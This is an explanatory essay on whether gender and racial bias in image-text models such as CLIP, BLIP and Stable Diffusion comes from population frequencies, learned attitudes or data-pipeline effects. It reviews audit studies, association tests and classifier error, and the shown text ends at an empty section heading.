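# Does bias in image-text models reflect population frequencies or attitudes toward identity?

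## How image-text models link people to words, and what the rival explanations claim

An image-text model is a machine-learning system trained on images paired with text, usually photographs and captions from the web. It can match pictures to words, describe a picture, answer questions about it or draw a new one. These models link some groups of people more than others to certain words, such as men to "engineer" or White faces to "American". Researchers agree that these links exist but disagree about where they come from.

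In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, released between 2022 and 2024, with five prompts for an engineer that did not mention gender. Each version produced 100 pictures, of which 96 or 97 showed men. The pictures were counted by a face-classification program, which agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 images. Women made up 16% of engineers in the United States in 2023, so their share of the pictures was about a quarter of their share of the engineering workforce.

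On the frequency explanation, most engineers are men, and the models have learned this but somewhat exaggerate it. On the attitude explanation, the people who took, posted and captioned the training photographs share an idea of who looks like an engineer, and the models have learned it. The pipeline explanation attributes the skew to how images reach a model and how it generates new ones, through factors such as which photographs circulate online, what their captions mention and which settings the generator runs on. All three explanations predict a majority of men, so the 96% figure can't be used to choose between them.

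### Three kinds of model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image fits a text. One part turns images into lists of numbers, and another does the same for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, in batches of 32,768. Training raised each image's score with its own text and lowered its score with every other text in the batch. CLIP doesn't generate images or text, so a user looking for an engineer gives it a set of photographs and sees which ones score highest against the word "engineer".

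Salesforce's BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) can also score image-text pairs, but it adds a component that generates text from an image, one word at a time. The model can therefore caption a photograph or answer a question about it, and any skew can be seen in whose photographs it labels "engineer" and whose race or gender it mentions in the caption.

Stable Diffusion generates images using a method described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, using the prompt to guide every step. Because different starting noise produces a different person, one picture reveals almost nothing about skew, so researchers tally results across a hundred or more.

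### Embeddings and the association test

An embedding is the list of numbers that a model assigns to an image or a text. CLIP compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. This is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the word "engineer" is (3, 4), a man's photograph is (4, 3) and a woman's photograph is (5, 0). Each has length 5. The man's photograph scores (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96 against the word, and the woman's scores (3×5 + 4×0)/25 = 0.60. If men's photographs generally score higher against the word than women's do, the model has a learned association, which is a measurable link between a group and a word, whatever its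 cause.

A single photograph might score high because of a hard hat in the background, so researchers compare sets. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built such a test for words alone. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a reaction-time test of how easily a person pairs two categories. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, applied it to images under the name embedding association test (EAT). It needs two sets of images, X and Y (men and women, say), and two sets of words, A and B (engineering words and nursing words). Each image w receives a score:

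s(w) = mean cosine similarity of w to the words in A − mean cosine similarity of w to the words in B

The effect size, d, compares the two sets of images:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the images

Suppose two men's photographs score 0.05 and 0.03, and two women's score 0.02 and 0.00. The means are 0.04 and 0.01, which differ by 0.03. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.021, so d is about 1.4. By a common convention in psychology 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. (Four photographs are far too few for a real test; Wolfe and Caliskan put the minimum at eight items per set.)

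Because their groups of faces differed in size, Wolfe and Caliskan divided by a pooled standard deviation, which measures the scatter inside each group and leaves out the gap between the groups. On the same four photographs, the pooled figure is 0.014, which raises d to 2.1. An effect size is a gap measured against scatter, so it cannot be converted into a percentage of engineers, and a d of 1.4 cannot be compared with the 84% of American engineers who are men. A small d also does not show that a model is free of stereotypes. According to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), the test can confirm that a stereotype is present but cannot prove that none is.

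### Four things that "bias" can mean

Caliskan and colleagues found that their test picked up three kinds of association. Some were morally neutral, as with flowers and insects. Some were troubling, as with race and gender, and others matched the facts about which careers men and women have. The test calculates every score the same way, so interpreting a score requires distinctions that the word "bias" obscures.

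A base rate is how common a group is in a stated population, called the reference class, so it changes when the reference class changes. Women are 16% of US engineers but 26% of US industrial engineers, according to the labour statistics that *MineTheGap* (2025) reproduces, and the figures would be different for engineers worldwide or engineers in web photographs. A census baseline is an official population or workforce figure that researchers compare with a model's output.

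A stereotype is a belief that members of a group tend to have some trait. It may be accurate ("most American engineers are men"), exaggerated ("hardly any are women") or false. An attitude is an evaluation of a group or a sense of who belongs. Someone can know the 16% figure and still feel that a woman on a building site is out of place. When applied to a model such as CLIP, "attitude" means a pattern inherited from people and doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

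A prototype is the kind of member that comes to mind first for a category. It need not be the most common kind. Chickens outnumber every other kind of bird, yet few people picture a chicken when they hear "bird". Prototypes can also make a majority look like the whole category. If 84% of engineers are men, a man is the best single guess for any engineer, so a model that always returned its best guess would draw only men, even if its estimate of the workforce were perfectly accurate. That would be amplification, meaning that the output is more skewed than the baseline.

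What counts as bias depends on the baseline. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) defines bias as any departure from an even split between men and women. A generator that exactly matched the American workforce would be off by 34 percentage points under that definition, but would show no bias when compared with the census baseline.

### Two probabilities that are easy to swap

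In a hypothetical workforce of 50,000 men and 50,000 women, 1,680 of the 2,000 engineers are men. The probability that an engineer is a man, written P(man | engineer), is 1,680/2,000, or 84%. The probability that a man is an engineer, P(engineer | man), is 1,680/50,000, or 3.4%. The probability that a woman is an engineer is 320/50,000, or 0.64%.

For a generator given the prompt "engineer", the relevant probability is P(man | engineer). For a question-answering model given a man's photograph and the question "Is this person an engineer?", it is P(engineer | man). With nothing else to go on, the better answer to that question is "no" for both men and women, so the 84% figure would not justify answering "yes" for men and "no" for women. The two probabilities are also easy to confuse when the subject is nationality, because the share of Americans who are White does not show how likely a person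 with an Asian face is to be American.

CLIP is trained to distinguish true image-text pairs from false ones, so its ideal score depends on how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance, rather than on either probability. In the imaginary workforce, men are 84% of engineers and 50% of everyone, a ratio of 1.68, while the ratio for women is 0.32. A model could reproduce these ratios and still give scores that look nothing like the percentages in a workforce table.

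### From population to output

What an image-text model produces depends on who is in the population, whom people photograph, which photographs they post, how they caption them, which image-text pairs developers keep for training, what the model learns, and how it samples an output. A skew can enter at any of these stages.

Even the population figures, which seem the most solid link, depend on what a word covers. "Cleaner" covers both American janitors, about 29% of whom are women, and maids and housekeepers, about 89% of whom are. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution with it. Who appears online also depends on who is photographed and which photos are posted. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) examines an annotated sample of web images and captions in which women account for 35% of the images, though they are about half of humanity.

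Captions determine which words go with which pictures. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) observe in *Data Matters Most* that CLIP-style training never supplies demographic labels, so social information has to come in through the text. People often mention a person's group only when it is unexpected, a habit known as marking. For example, they caption a photograph of a woman "female engineer" and one of a man "engineer". The word "engineer" on its own then appears mostly with pictures of men, even if the collection includes many women.

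Developers choose which image-text pairs to keep, and none of the main collections is a random sample. Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query, which reduces the difference in frequency between common and rare subjects. The public LAION collections, on which early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained, were filtered using the original CLIP, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes. One model's associations could therefore affect which pairs the next model trained on. For BLIP, Li and colleagues used a captioning model to write new captions for web images and a filter to remove any text, old or new, that it classed as not matching the image.

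Models differ more in what they learn than a fixed population would lead us to expect. Al Sahili and colleagues compared models trained with the same objective on different collections of 400 million image-text pairs. They measured how far the rate of crime-related labels differed between men's and women's portraits in a balanced set. With the larger image encoder, the relative gap was 23% for OpenAI's CLIP and 218% for its LAION-trained counterpart. With the smaller encoder, it was 119% for OpenAI's model and 45% for the LAION one. The training data clearly matter, but which collection produces the larger gap depends on the encoder. Among the six newer generators in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), five drew surgeons as men 92% to 100% of the time, while the sixth, FLUX, leaned towards women. The real population of surgeons was the same for all six, so the difference must arise somewhere between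 that population and the generated images.

The last stage is sampling, where image generators use a setting called the guidance scale. Raising it makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but somewhat less varied. Gupta and Brown set it to 7.5. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits a generator's total skew into two parts. Model bias is the distance from the target at a reference setting, and guidance bias is the change when the user moves the scale away from that setting.

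A toy calculation shows how much bias guidance could add. In the usual idealisation, guidance at scale w weights each possible picture by the probability of the prompt given that picture, raised to the power w. Suppose pictures of the imaginary workforce differed only in gender. At w = 1, men would outnumber women 5.25 to 1, making up 84% of the output, which matches their share of the workforce. At w = 2, the ratio would be 5.25 squared, or 27.6 to 1, and men would make up 96.5%. That result is close to the Stable Diffusion figure only by chance, since at w = 7.5 the same formula would produce almost no women, and real pictures differ in much besides gender. But the formula gets the direction of the effect right. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) showed mathematically, and then on large image generators,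 that stronger guidance exaggerates distinctive features and concentrates outputs around a single point, up to a limit. The paper did not study demographic groups.

A safety filter can skew the results further after the images are generated. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, captions from photographs of women produced 52% of the generated images that Stable Diffusion's filter flagged as unsafe, although women made up only 35% of the source images.

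### Where each explanation puts the skew

The frequency explanation says that bias starts with the makeup of the population. Men outnumber women among engineers, for example, and the training data and model reproduce that imbalance, perhaps exaggerating it during sampling. If so, the share of women in a model's images of each occupation should rise and fall with their actual share of that occupation. Audits have tested this prediction, and some results fit it poorly. Women are 82% of American social workers but made up 22% of the social workers in images from one version of Stable Diffusion.

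The attitude explanation attributes the skew to people's choices about whom to photograph, what to post and what to write in captions. It holds that these choices express views about who is typical or who belongs, and that models learn from them. Wolfe and Caliskan argue that the associations their models make with the word "American" also "reflect attitudes related to identity", not only the size of the White population. If this explanation is right, the skew should persist where base rates are equal or point the other way, and it should follow attitudes that researchers have measured in people.

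The pipeline explanation attributes the skew to image supply, captioning conventions, training filters and sampling settings. Researchers can test it by rewriting the captions or lowering the guidance scale. If the explanation is right, the skew should change even though the population and public opinion stay the same.

These claims are hard to separate because different causes can produce the same overall skew. Selection at each step multiplies the ratio of men to women. If the ratio starts at 5.25 to 1, and posting favours men by a factor of 1.5, captioning by another 1.5 and sampling by 2, the output is 96% male without a large distortion at any step. Captions pose a particular difficulty, because finding a skew in them would not show why people wrote them that way. Someone may write "female engineer" because women engineers are rare, because this one seemed out of place, or because a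 photo agency wants searchable keywords, and the training data would look identical in each case. Image supply raises a similar problem for the frequency explanation, since a model could learn exactly how often web photographs of engineers show men and still be wrong about the proportion of men among working engineers.

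## The view that models reflect how common groups are

Image generators generally depict a higher share of women in occupations where women make up more of the workforce, as the frequency explanation predicts. The first evidence for this explanation came from text-only language models.

### The case for frequency

Caliskan and colleagues used word embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. For each of 50 occupations, they measured how much closer its name was to words such as "woman" and "she" than to words such as "man" and "he". They then compared these scores with women's share of each occupation in 2015, as counted by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Scores for 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jamie, correlated at 0.84 with the share of people with each name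 who were women in the 1990 census. Few people have strong views about whether someone named Jamie should be a woman, so the result for names seems to reflect how often women have each name.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared word associations with women's share of occupations over time, using a separate embedding for each decade of American writing from 1910 to 1990. In every decade, occupations with more women lay closer to words for women. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average association moved towards neutral as women's share of the occupations grew. A given association score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in every decade. For example, a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12% female. In a modern embedding built from Google News, occupations split evenly between men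 and women had no measurable association with either gender.

The size of the correlation depends on the list of jobs. Caliskan and colleagues kept only occupations they could reduce to a single word. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared 62 occupations with official British statistics and found a correlation of 0.57.

Image generators show the same pattern. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, collected 50 pictures per occupation from each of two generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, and had three crowd workers label each picture. Across 43 occupations, women's share of the pictures correlated with their share of the US workforce at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, pooled pictures from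 13 commercial generators and found correlations of 0.87 with US labour figures and 0.89 with global ones. Contreras writes for Aymara, a company that sells automated evaluations of this kind, and used its software to write the prompts and score the pictures. A human rater checked 140 of the scores and agreed with 135.

These results are strong evidence that the models' gender associations are related to the makeup of the workforce. But the models could have learned people's stereotypes rather than the actual proportions, because stereotypes follow the workforce too. Garg and colleagues ran a regression that included both women's actual share of each occupation and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female it is. The ratings still predicted the embedding's gender associations, but women's share was no longer a significant predictor. This favours stereotypes over actual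 proportions, though not decisively. Raters and embeddings both respond to the word "nurse" itself, whereas a census figure has to be matched to the word through an official category, and a regression tends to favour the predictor that fits the wording better.

The correlations were high for gender, but when Naik and Nushi repeated the comparison for race, the figures fell to 0.18 and 0.20 for the share of White workers and to 0.30 and 0.51 for the share of Black workers. DALL-E 2 generated no Black people for 72% of the occupations. Some of the drop may be statistical, because less variation tends to lower a correlation. Women's share runs from almost none to almost all across occupations, while the share of any racial group varies less.

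### Correlation and calibration

A generator is calibrated if women's share of its pictures of each occupation equals their share of the workers in that occupation. The two sets of shares can correlate perfectly even if the generator is not calibrated. Suppose women hold 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the jobs in four occupations, and a generator draws women in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the corresponding pictures. The correlation is 1, but the generator has halved women's share in every occupation and shows two mostly female occupations as mostly male.

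In Naik and Nushi's study, the share of women in generated pictures correlated well with official figures across occupations but was often far from them. Only 8 of the 43 occupations in DALL-E 2's pictures, and 7 of 43 in Stable Diffusion's, came within five percentage points of the official share. With only 50 pictures per occupation, even a perfectly calibrated generator would miss that range about half the time for an evenly split occupation, and less often for a lopsided one. It should therefore still have come within the range for 20 or more of the 43. The errors went in both directions. DALL-E 2 produced too few women as bartenders and bus drivers and too many as primary school teachers. Stable Diffusion produced too many women as pilots and police officers. For telemarketers, DALL-E 2 produced too many women and Stable Diffusion too few.

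Image generators sometimes reverse real demographic differences between occupations. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) compared 100 Stable Diffusion pictures for each of ten occupations with US figures. Much of the mismatch was exaggeration: 99% of the software developers were White, against 56% in the workforce, and every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was a woman. But the generator drew mostly non-White cooks and mostly White chefs, although a larger share of cooks than of chefs in the US is White. Exaggerating the true frequencies would not produce this reversal. However, Bianchi and colleagues assigned race by checking which group's average face each picture most resembled inside CLIP, so an association in CLIP between chefs and White people could have influenced the count.

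Contreras's correlation of 0.89 seems less impressive given the study's design. The software wrote 25 prompts for stereotypically male occupations, 25 for stereotypically female ones and 25 for occupations with no strong stereotype. These form three well-separated clusters, and the distance between them accounts for most of the correlation. A generator that drew the same share of men for every job in a cluster, using the cluster averages in the table below, would correlate with the US figures at 0.89. The real generators' correlation was 0.87. Within a single cluster, the correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.59. Chance lowers those figures, because each occupation's share is based on at most 13 pictures, one per generator. Even so, the pooled correlation mostly reflects the distinction between "men's" and "women's" jobs, which generators could pick up from stereotypes as easily as from statistics.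 The labour figures are also second-hand, because Contreras asked four language models to look them up and took the median answer.

The averages are more informative than the correlation. This table gives the percentage of men in each cluster for five of the 13 generators, chosen to show the spread.

| | Female-typed jobs | Neutral jobs | Male-typed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 17.0 | 49.8 | 81.1 |
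| All 13 generators | 22.5 | 68.3 | 93.0 |
| Recraft V3 | 24 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16 | 88 | 96 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 16 | 44 | 96 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 4 | 40 | 96 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37.5 | 44 | 64 |

Contreras concludes that the generators exaggerate the workforce's gender imbalance in both directions, and states that in female-typed jobs they drew 5.6 points fewer men than the US workforce contains. But the averages for those jobs are 22.5% men in the pictures and 17.0% in the workforce, so the generators drew more men, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Taken together, the 13 generators drew a larger share of men than the workforce has in every job cluster, and the largest excess, 18.5 points, was in the neutral jobs. Among the five generators in the table, only Gen-4 clearly exaggerated the imbalance in both male-typed and female-typed jobs.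 With about 25 pictures per cell, a single generator's figure near 50% could be off by about 20 points.

### A large audit and its classifier

Gupta and Brown's pictures of engineers came from a larger audit of 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female. The audit used 100 pictures per occupation from each of four Stable Diffusion versions, or 8,000 in all. In official figures, women's share of the workforce averages almost exactly half across the 20 occupations. A generator that matched those figures would therefore have drawn about 50% men, but Gupta and Brown counted 76.4%. In the ten historically female occupations, where men are about 19% of the workforce, they counted 57.6% men. In the ten historically male ones, their counts imply about 95% men, against 80% in the workforce.

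Newer versions did not steadily improve. The share of men was 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% in version 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women make up 48% of scientists in the US figures but were between 1% and 18% of the scientists generated. In version 2.1, 17% of teachers were women, compared with 74% in the workforce. Pilots were a rare exception, as the three earlier versions generated a slightly higher share of women than the profession has.

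If accurate, the 57.6% figure would seriously undermine the frequency explanation, because exaggerating a female majority cannot produce a male one. But the figure depends on DeepFace, the open-source program that labelled every face. Gupta and Brown acknowledge that DeepFace learned from real photographs, that it offers only two gender labels, and that a single reviewer checked just 50 of its labels. They also ran it with a setting that returns a label even when it finds no face. They argue that only a large, consistent error in one direction could explain the result, and they consider such an error implausible.

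Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, found an error of that kind. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the four versions in the audit, for faces of Asian, Black and White women and men, specifying only race and gender. DeepFace then labelled 99.6% of the men correctly but only 51.1% of the women. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) also found that DeepFace's errors were concentrated on women, especially those classed as unattractive. If DeepFace mislabelled women throughout the audit at the rate Doh and colleagues found, a count of 57.6% men would correspond to a true figure of about 17%, close to men's share of the workforce.

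The error rate can't have been that high for every occupation. DeepFace labelled between 58% and 65% of the audit's nurses as women, which is more than a 51.1% success rate would allow even if every nurse was a woman. At that success rate, the reviewer should also have found about 11 wrong labels in 50, but found only two. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) reports only minor differences between DeepFace's labels and human ones on generated faces, but warns that a program's labels may sway the people who review them.

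DeepFace's gender labels can be checked against other studies of generated nurses. *Beyond the Prompt* used labels assigned by eye and found that all six generators drew every nurse as a woman under every wording of the prompt. One of the six was SDXL, for which Gupta and Brown report 40% men. Naik and Nushi's crowd workers saw almost only women among the nurses from the first Stable Diffusion, while DeepFace found 35% men among those from version 1.5. Differences between the prompts probably don't explain gaps this large. Most likely, DeepFace mistook many women for men, and the true figure for female-typed jobs is well below 57.6%. The figures for male-typed jobs are much more reliable. Even at Doh and colleagues' error rate, about 93% of the engineers would be men, still more than the 84% in the workforce.

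### Three predictions about social workers

Social work is more useful than engineering for distinguishing three accounts of how an image generator behaves, because 82% of American social workers are women. If the generator matches population frequency, about 82% of the social workers it draws will be women. If it exaggerates the stereotype, the share will be higher, perhaps close to 100%. If it tends to draw men whatever the job, the share will be lower.

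In the three older versions that Gupta and Brown tested, 20% to 22% of the social workers were women, though elsewhere the paper gives a range that reaches 29%. This fits a pull towards men but neither of the other accounts. Misreading alone is unlikely to explain it. If 82% of the social workers in the images were women, DeepFace would have had to mistake nearly three quarters of them for men to bring the figure down to 22%, and Doh and colleagues found that it mistook about half.

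Shrinkage, the pull of an estimate towards an even split when the evidence behind it is weak, can't reconcile the frequency explanation with these figures. If the training data contained few social workers, shrinkage could bring their figure down from 82% towards 50%, but not past it to 22%. It would also make engineers less male than the workforce, when the generators made them more so.

DeepFace classified about 55% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as women. If that figure is accurate, it is still below women's share of the workforce and would fit a weaker bias towards men. But classifier error could explain the whole gap. If DeepFace misread a third of the women as men, a true share of 82% would appear as 55%. Until someone labels the images by eye, the result is compatible with a model that matches the workforce.

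Contreras does not report social workers separately, so the evidence on other recent generators comes from groups of jobs. Across female-typed jobs, the 13 commercial generators from mid-2025 drew an average of 22.5% men, close to the 17.0% in US workforce figures and the 19.7% in global ones. That average is consistent with models reflecting frequency, but individual generators varied widely. Gen-4 exaggerated the stereotype, drawing 4% men, while Nova Canvas drew roughly twice the share of men found in the workforce.

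### The male default

A male default is a tendency to draw a man when the prompt gives little indication of gender. It is easiest to see in occupations with an evenly split workforce, where neither frequency nor an exaggeration of it would predict a majority of men. The clearest example is the 68.3% male share that Contreras found for neutral jobs. In the word embeddings that Garg and colleagues studied, by contrast, evenly split occupations leaned toward neither gender.

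The default to men extends beyond work. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five open generators 3,217 prompts about "a person", or a similar neutral phrase, in everyday situations. They labelled the images with a model they had checked against human judgements, and kept almost 2.3 million after discarding those with no clear gender. Prompts that only named a place produced mostly men. Schools, childcare settings and student housing were the only types of place that consistently produced more women, and even schools reached only 68%. Among activities, women made up 88% of the people looking after babies but 13% of those watching television and 9% of those playing computer games. Young men do spend more time than young women on television and games, but Girrbach and colleagues cite research showing that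 the belief that gamers are mostly male is largely a stereotype.

Yet the default gender varies with the generator and the prompt. Given only the word "person", DALL-E 2 drew 70% men in Naik and Nushi's study, while the first Stable Diffusion drew 66% women. Its close successor, version 1.5, drew mostly men for the occupations Gupta and Brown tested, so any tendency to draw men in that family of models may apply more to people at work than to people in general. Asked for portraits in *Beyond the Prompt*, FLUX, one of the five generators in Girrbach and colleagues' study, drew women as 77% of surgeons and 91% of paramedics. Adding "corporate" to the prompt raised men's share of the surgeons to 67%, and adding "beautiful" lowered it to 5%. For Contreras's neutral jobs, Recraft V3 drew 96% men and Gen-4 drew 40% from the same prompts.

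The makeup of the workforce is fixed, so it can't explain such differences. The frequency explanation can still account for a male default if the relevant population is people in web photographs, where men outnumber women, rather than workers. But it then no longer predicts that the models' pictures will match the census, and its proponents would also need to explain why the photographs contain so many men.

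## The view that models have learned attitudes about who belongs

Nationality is harder than occupation to explain by frequency. People can know how many Americans are Asian and still picture someone White when they hear "American". In 2022, Wolfe and Caliskan used this point to argue for the attitude explanation. They accept that White people are the largest racial group in the United States, but argue that the link between "American" and White in image-text models also comes from a shared idea of who belongs. They adapted their tests from studies of people by the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji, who reported in 2005 that American volunteers paired American symbols more easily with White faces than with Asian ones.

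### The faces and the models

The test images came from the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 portraits that psychologists use to study race. Each volunteer stated their own race or ethnicity as Asian, Black, Latina/o or White, then faced the camera with a neutral expression, in a grey T-shirt, against a white background, so clothing and setting give no hint of nationality. The database's makers recruited every volunteer in the United States, so most people in all four groups were probably American, though some may not have been citizens. The models received only the pictures, not the information about where the volunteers were recruited.

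Wolfe and Caliskan tested CLIP, BLIP and a third model, SLIP. SLIP has the same training objective as CLIP, but also learns to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same image. It was trained on 15 million image-text pairs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, while CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs and BLIP on 129 million. About 115 million of BLIP's pairs came from a LAION collection that had been filtered using CLIP, so SLIP is a more independent check on CLIP's results than BLIP is.

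### "We", "they" and three American traits

The first test compares faces with eight words for an in-group ("we", "our", "ourselves", "ours", "us", "familiar", "similar", "here") and eight for an out-group, such as "they", "other" and "there". None of the words refers to America, but CLIP converts text to lower case, which makes "us" and "US" the same word. The word "we" can remind a volunteer of a group they belong to, but a model belongs to no group, so its scores can only reflect whose pictures tend to appear with such words.

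The other tests use phrases about three traits that Devos and Banaji's respondents considered central to being American: patriotism, being born in the country, and treating people of all races and backgrounds equally. For being born in the country, Wolfe and Caliskan used a phrase describing the opposite, "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America". Each score compares a phrase's similarity to White faces with its similarity to another group's faces, and is again scaled by the pooled standard deviation. In the table, a positive number means the in-group words or the phrase are closer to White faces, and "n.s." means the difference is not statistically significant.

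| Test | Model | White vs Asian | White vs Black | White vs Latina/o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We/They | CLIP | 0.46 | −0.01 (n.s.) | 0.45 |
| | BLIP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| | SLIP | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Patriotic | CLIP | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| | BLIP | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| | SLIP | 0.35 | 1.23 | 0.15 (n.s.) |
| Immigrant | CLIP | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| | BLIP | −1.03 | −1.50 | −1.38 |
| | SLIP | −1.06 | 0.12 (n.s.) | −1.71 |
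| Treats all equally | CLIP | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |
| | BLIP | −0.97 | −3.10 | −1.09 |
| | SLIP | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.05 (n.s.) |

The We/They effects for White and Asian faces are moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.46 means that a random White face leans further towards "we" than a random Asian face about 63% of the time, and a d of 0.64 raises this to 67%. The immigrant effects are much stronger. In CLIP, a random Asian face lies closer to the immigrant phrase than a random White face does about 80% of the time.

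BLIP's −3.10 for equal treatment looks so large partly because of the pooled formula. Dividing by the standard deviation of all the images would give about −1.7, and that version cannot exceed 2 in magnitude when the groups are equal in size. A bigger problem is that the phrase contains "all races and backgrounds", and captions that mention race may accompany photographs of Black and Asian people more often. The score would then reflect the topic of the phrase and would not be evidence of an attitude about who treats others fairly. Wolfe and Caliskan do not report testing a phrase about someone who treats people of all races *unequally*, which would help to settle this. If that phrase also lay closer to Black faces, the topic would be the more likely cause.

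### BLIP's answers and captions

Besides measuring association scores, Wolfe and Caliskan asked BLIP's question-answering version, "Is this person an American?" It answered yes for 96.7% of White people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latina/o people and 2.8% of Asian people, or about three of just over a hundred Asian faces.

They then asked BLIP, "What state does this person live in?" It named a US state for every White face, usually New York (65%) or Ohio (29%). For Asian faces, it answered "China" 53.2% of the time and "California" 33.9%. It placed most Latina/o people in California and nearly all Black people in New York or South Carolina, split equally between the two.

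The captioning version of BLIP mentioned race more often for some groups than for others. Depending on how many candidate words Wolfe and Caliskan let the model choose among, its captions mentioned race for 13% to 37% of Asian people and 2% to 18% of Black people. They never mentioned race for White people, and did so for Latina/o people only when the model misclassified them as Asian or Black. When a caption gave a Black person's race, it used "African American" 93% of the time, whereas captions called Asian people "Asian", never "Asian American". Some captions called Asian and Latina women "oriental". Others mentioned black ties on men in grey T-shirts, or dreadlocks on people who had none, so the model was clearly adding details that often accompany such faces.

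On the attitude explanation, BLIP's captions leave out White because it is the expected race and mention other races because they differ from it. But people who write captions also often mention race only when the person isn't White, and BLIP may have copied this habit without having anything that could be called an attitude. The wording of captions could also have affected BLIP's yes-or-no answers. The term "African American" puts the word "American" next to photographs of Black people, which may be one reason BLIP called many more Black than Asian people American.

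### Redrawing portraits as "an American person"

For the last experiment, Wolfe and Caliskan used VQGAN-CLIP, an early image generator that alters a picture step by step to raise its CLIP similarity to a prompt. They gave it each portrait as a starting image, with the prompt "an American person", and measured the brightness of a small patch of forehead. Over 80 steps, average brightness in the portraits of Black people rose by 35%, from about 135 to 182 on a scale that normally runs to 255. It rose by 20.4% for Latina/o people, 15.7% for White people and 13% for Asian people. After that, American flags, bald eagles and long blonde hair began to cover the foreheads.

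The increase in brightness for Black people fits a link between "American" and White skin. The increase for White people is harder to explain, because their portraits already showed White people but still brightened more than those of Asian people. Wolfe and Caliskan report no comparison run with a prompt such as "a person" or "a Nigerian person", so they can't separate the effect of "American" from the generator's general effect on portraits. The generator had been trained on paintings, and if it moved every portrait towards the same brightness whatever the prompt, the darkest ones would brighten most. This experiment is the weakest of the set, although it produced the most striking pictures.

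### Why population may not be enough

Wolfe and Caliskan's main argument against a pure population account compares where BLIP placed people with whether it labeled them American. BLIP placed 90.8% of Latina/o people in California or New York but labeled only 61.1% American. It therefore placed at least 29.7% of them in a US state while labeling them as not American. The same subtraction gives at least 25% for Black people and 31% for Asian people. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that these models associate "American" with more than living in the country.

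This mismatch could have more ordinary causes. The second question assumes the person lives in a state, and a model trained to give short answers will usually name one. New York seems to have been a default guess. Many people who live in California are also not American citizens. But these points do not explain why the mismatch is so lopsided, since BLIP named a state for every White person and also called nearly all of them American.

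The differences between traits also support this view. A model that had learned only that most Americans are White should link White faces with every phrase describing a typical American. CLIP and BLIP linked them with patriotism but not with equal treatment. Devos and Banaji's respondents made the same distinction. They saw equal treatment as central to American identity but rated White Americans as less likely to practise it than Asian or African Americans. Census figures don't measure patriotism or fair-mindedness, so the models can't have learned this pattern from the size of each group. Doubt over the wording of the equal-treatment phrase considerably weakens the argument. The patriotism results don't have that problem, but most of those effects are small or moderate.

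BLIP's ranking of the groups also differs from their order by population. Latina/o people outnumber Black people in the United States, but BLIP labeled Black people American more often than it did Latina/o people. Its ranking matches a survey that Wolfe and Caliskan cite, in which the psychologists Linda Zou and Sapna Cheryan found that Americans saw Black Americans as relatively American, and Latina/o and Asian Americans as foreign.

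The frequency explanation can account for BLIP's ranking of the groups, but not for the size of the gap between them. The share of US residents born abroad is highest among Asian people, followed by Latina/o, Black and White people, which is also BLIP's order. A model that had learned who tends to be an immigrant would produce this ranking and most of the immigrant scores in the table. But most Asian people living in the United States are citizens, so 2.8% is far too low for a group recruited there. That figure is plausible only if the reference class is everyone in the world with an Asian face, and on that basis 68.5% would be far too high for Black people.

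### Results that do not fit

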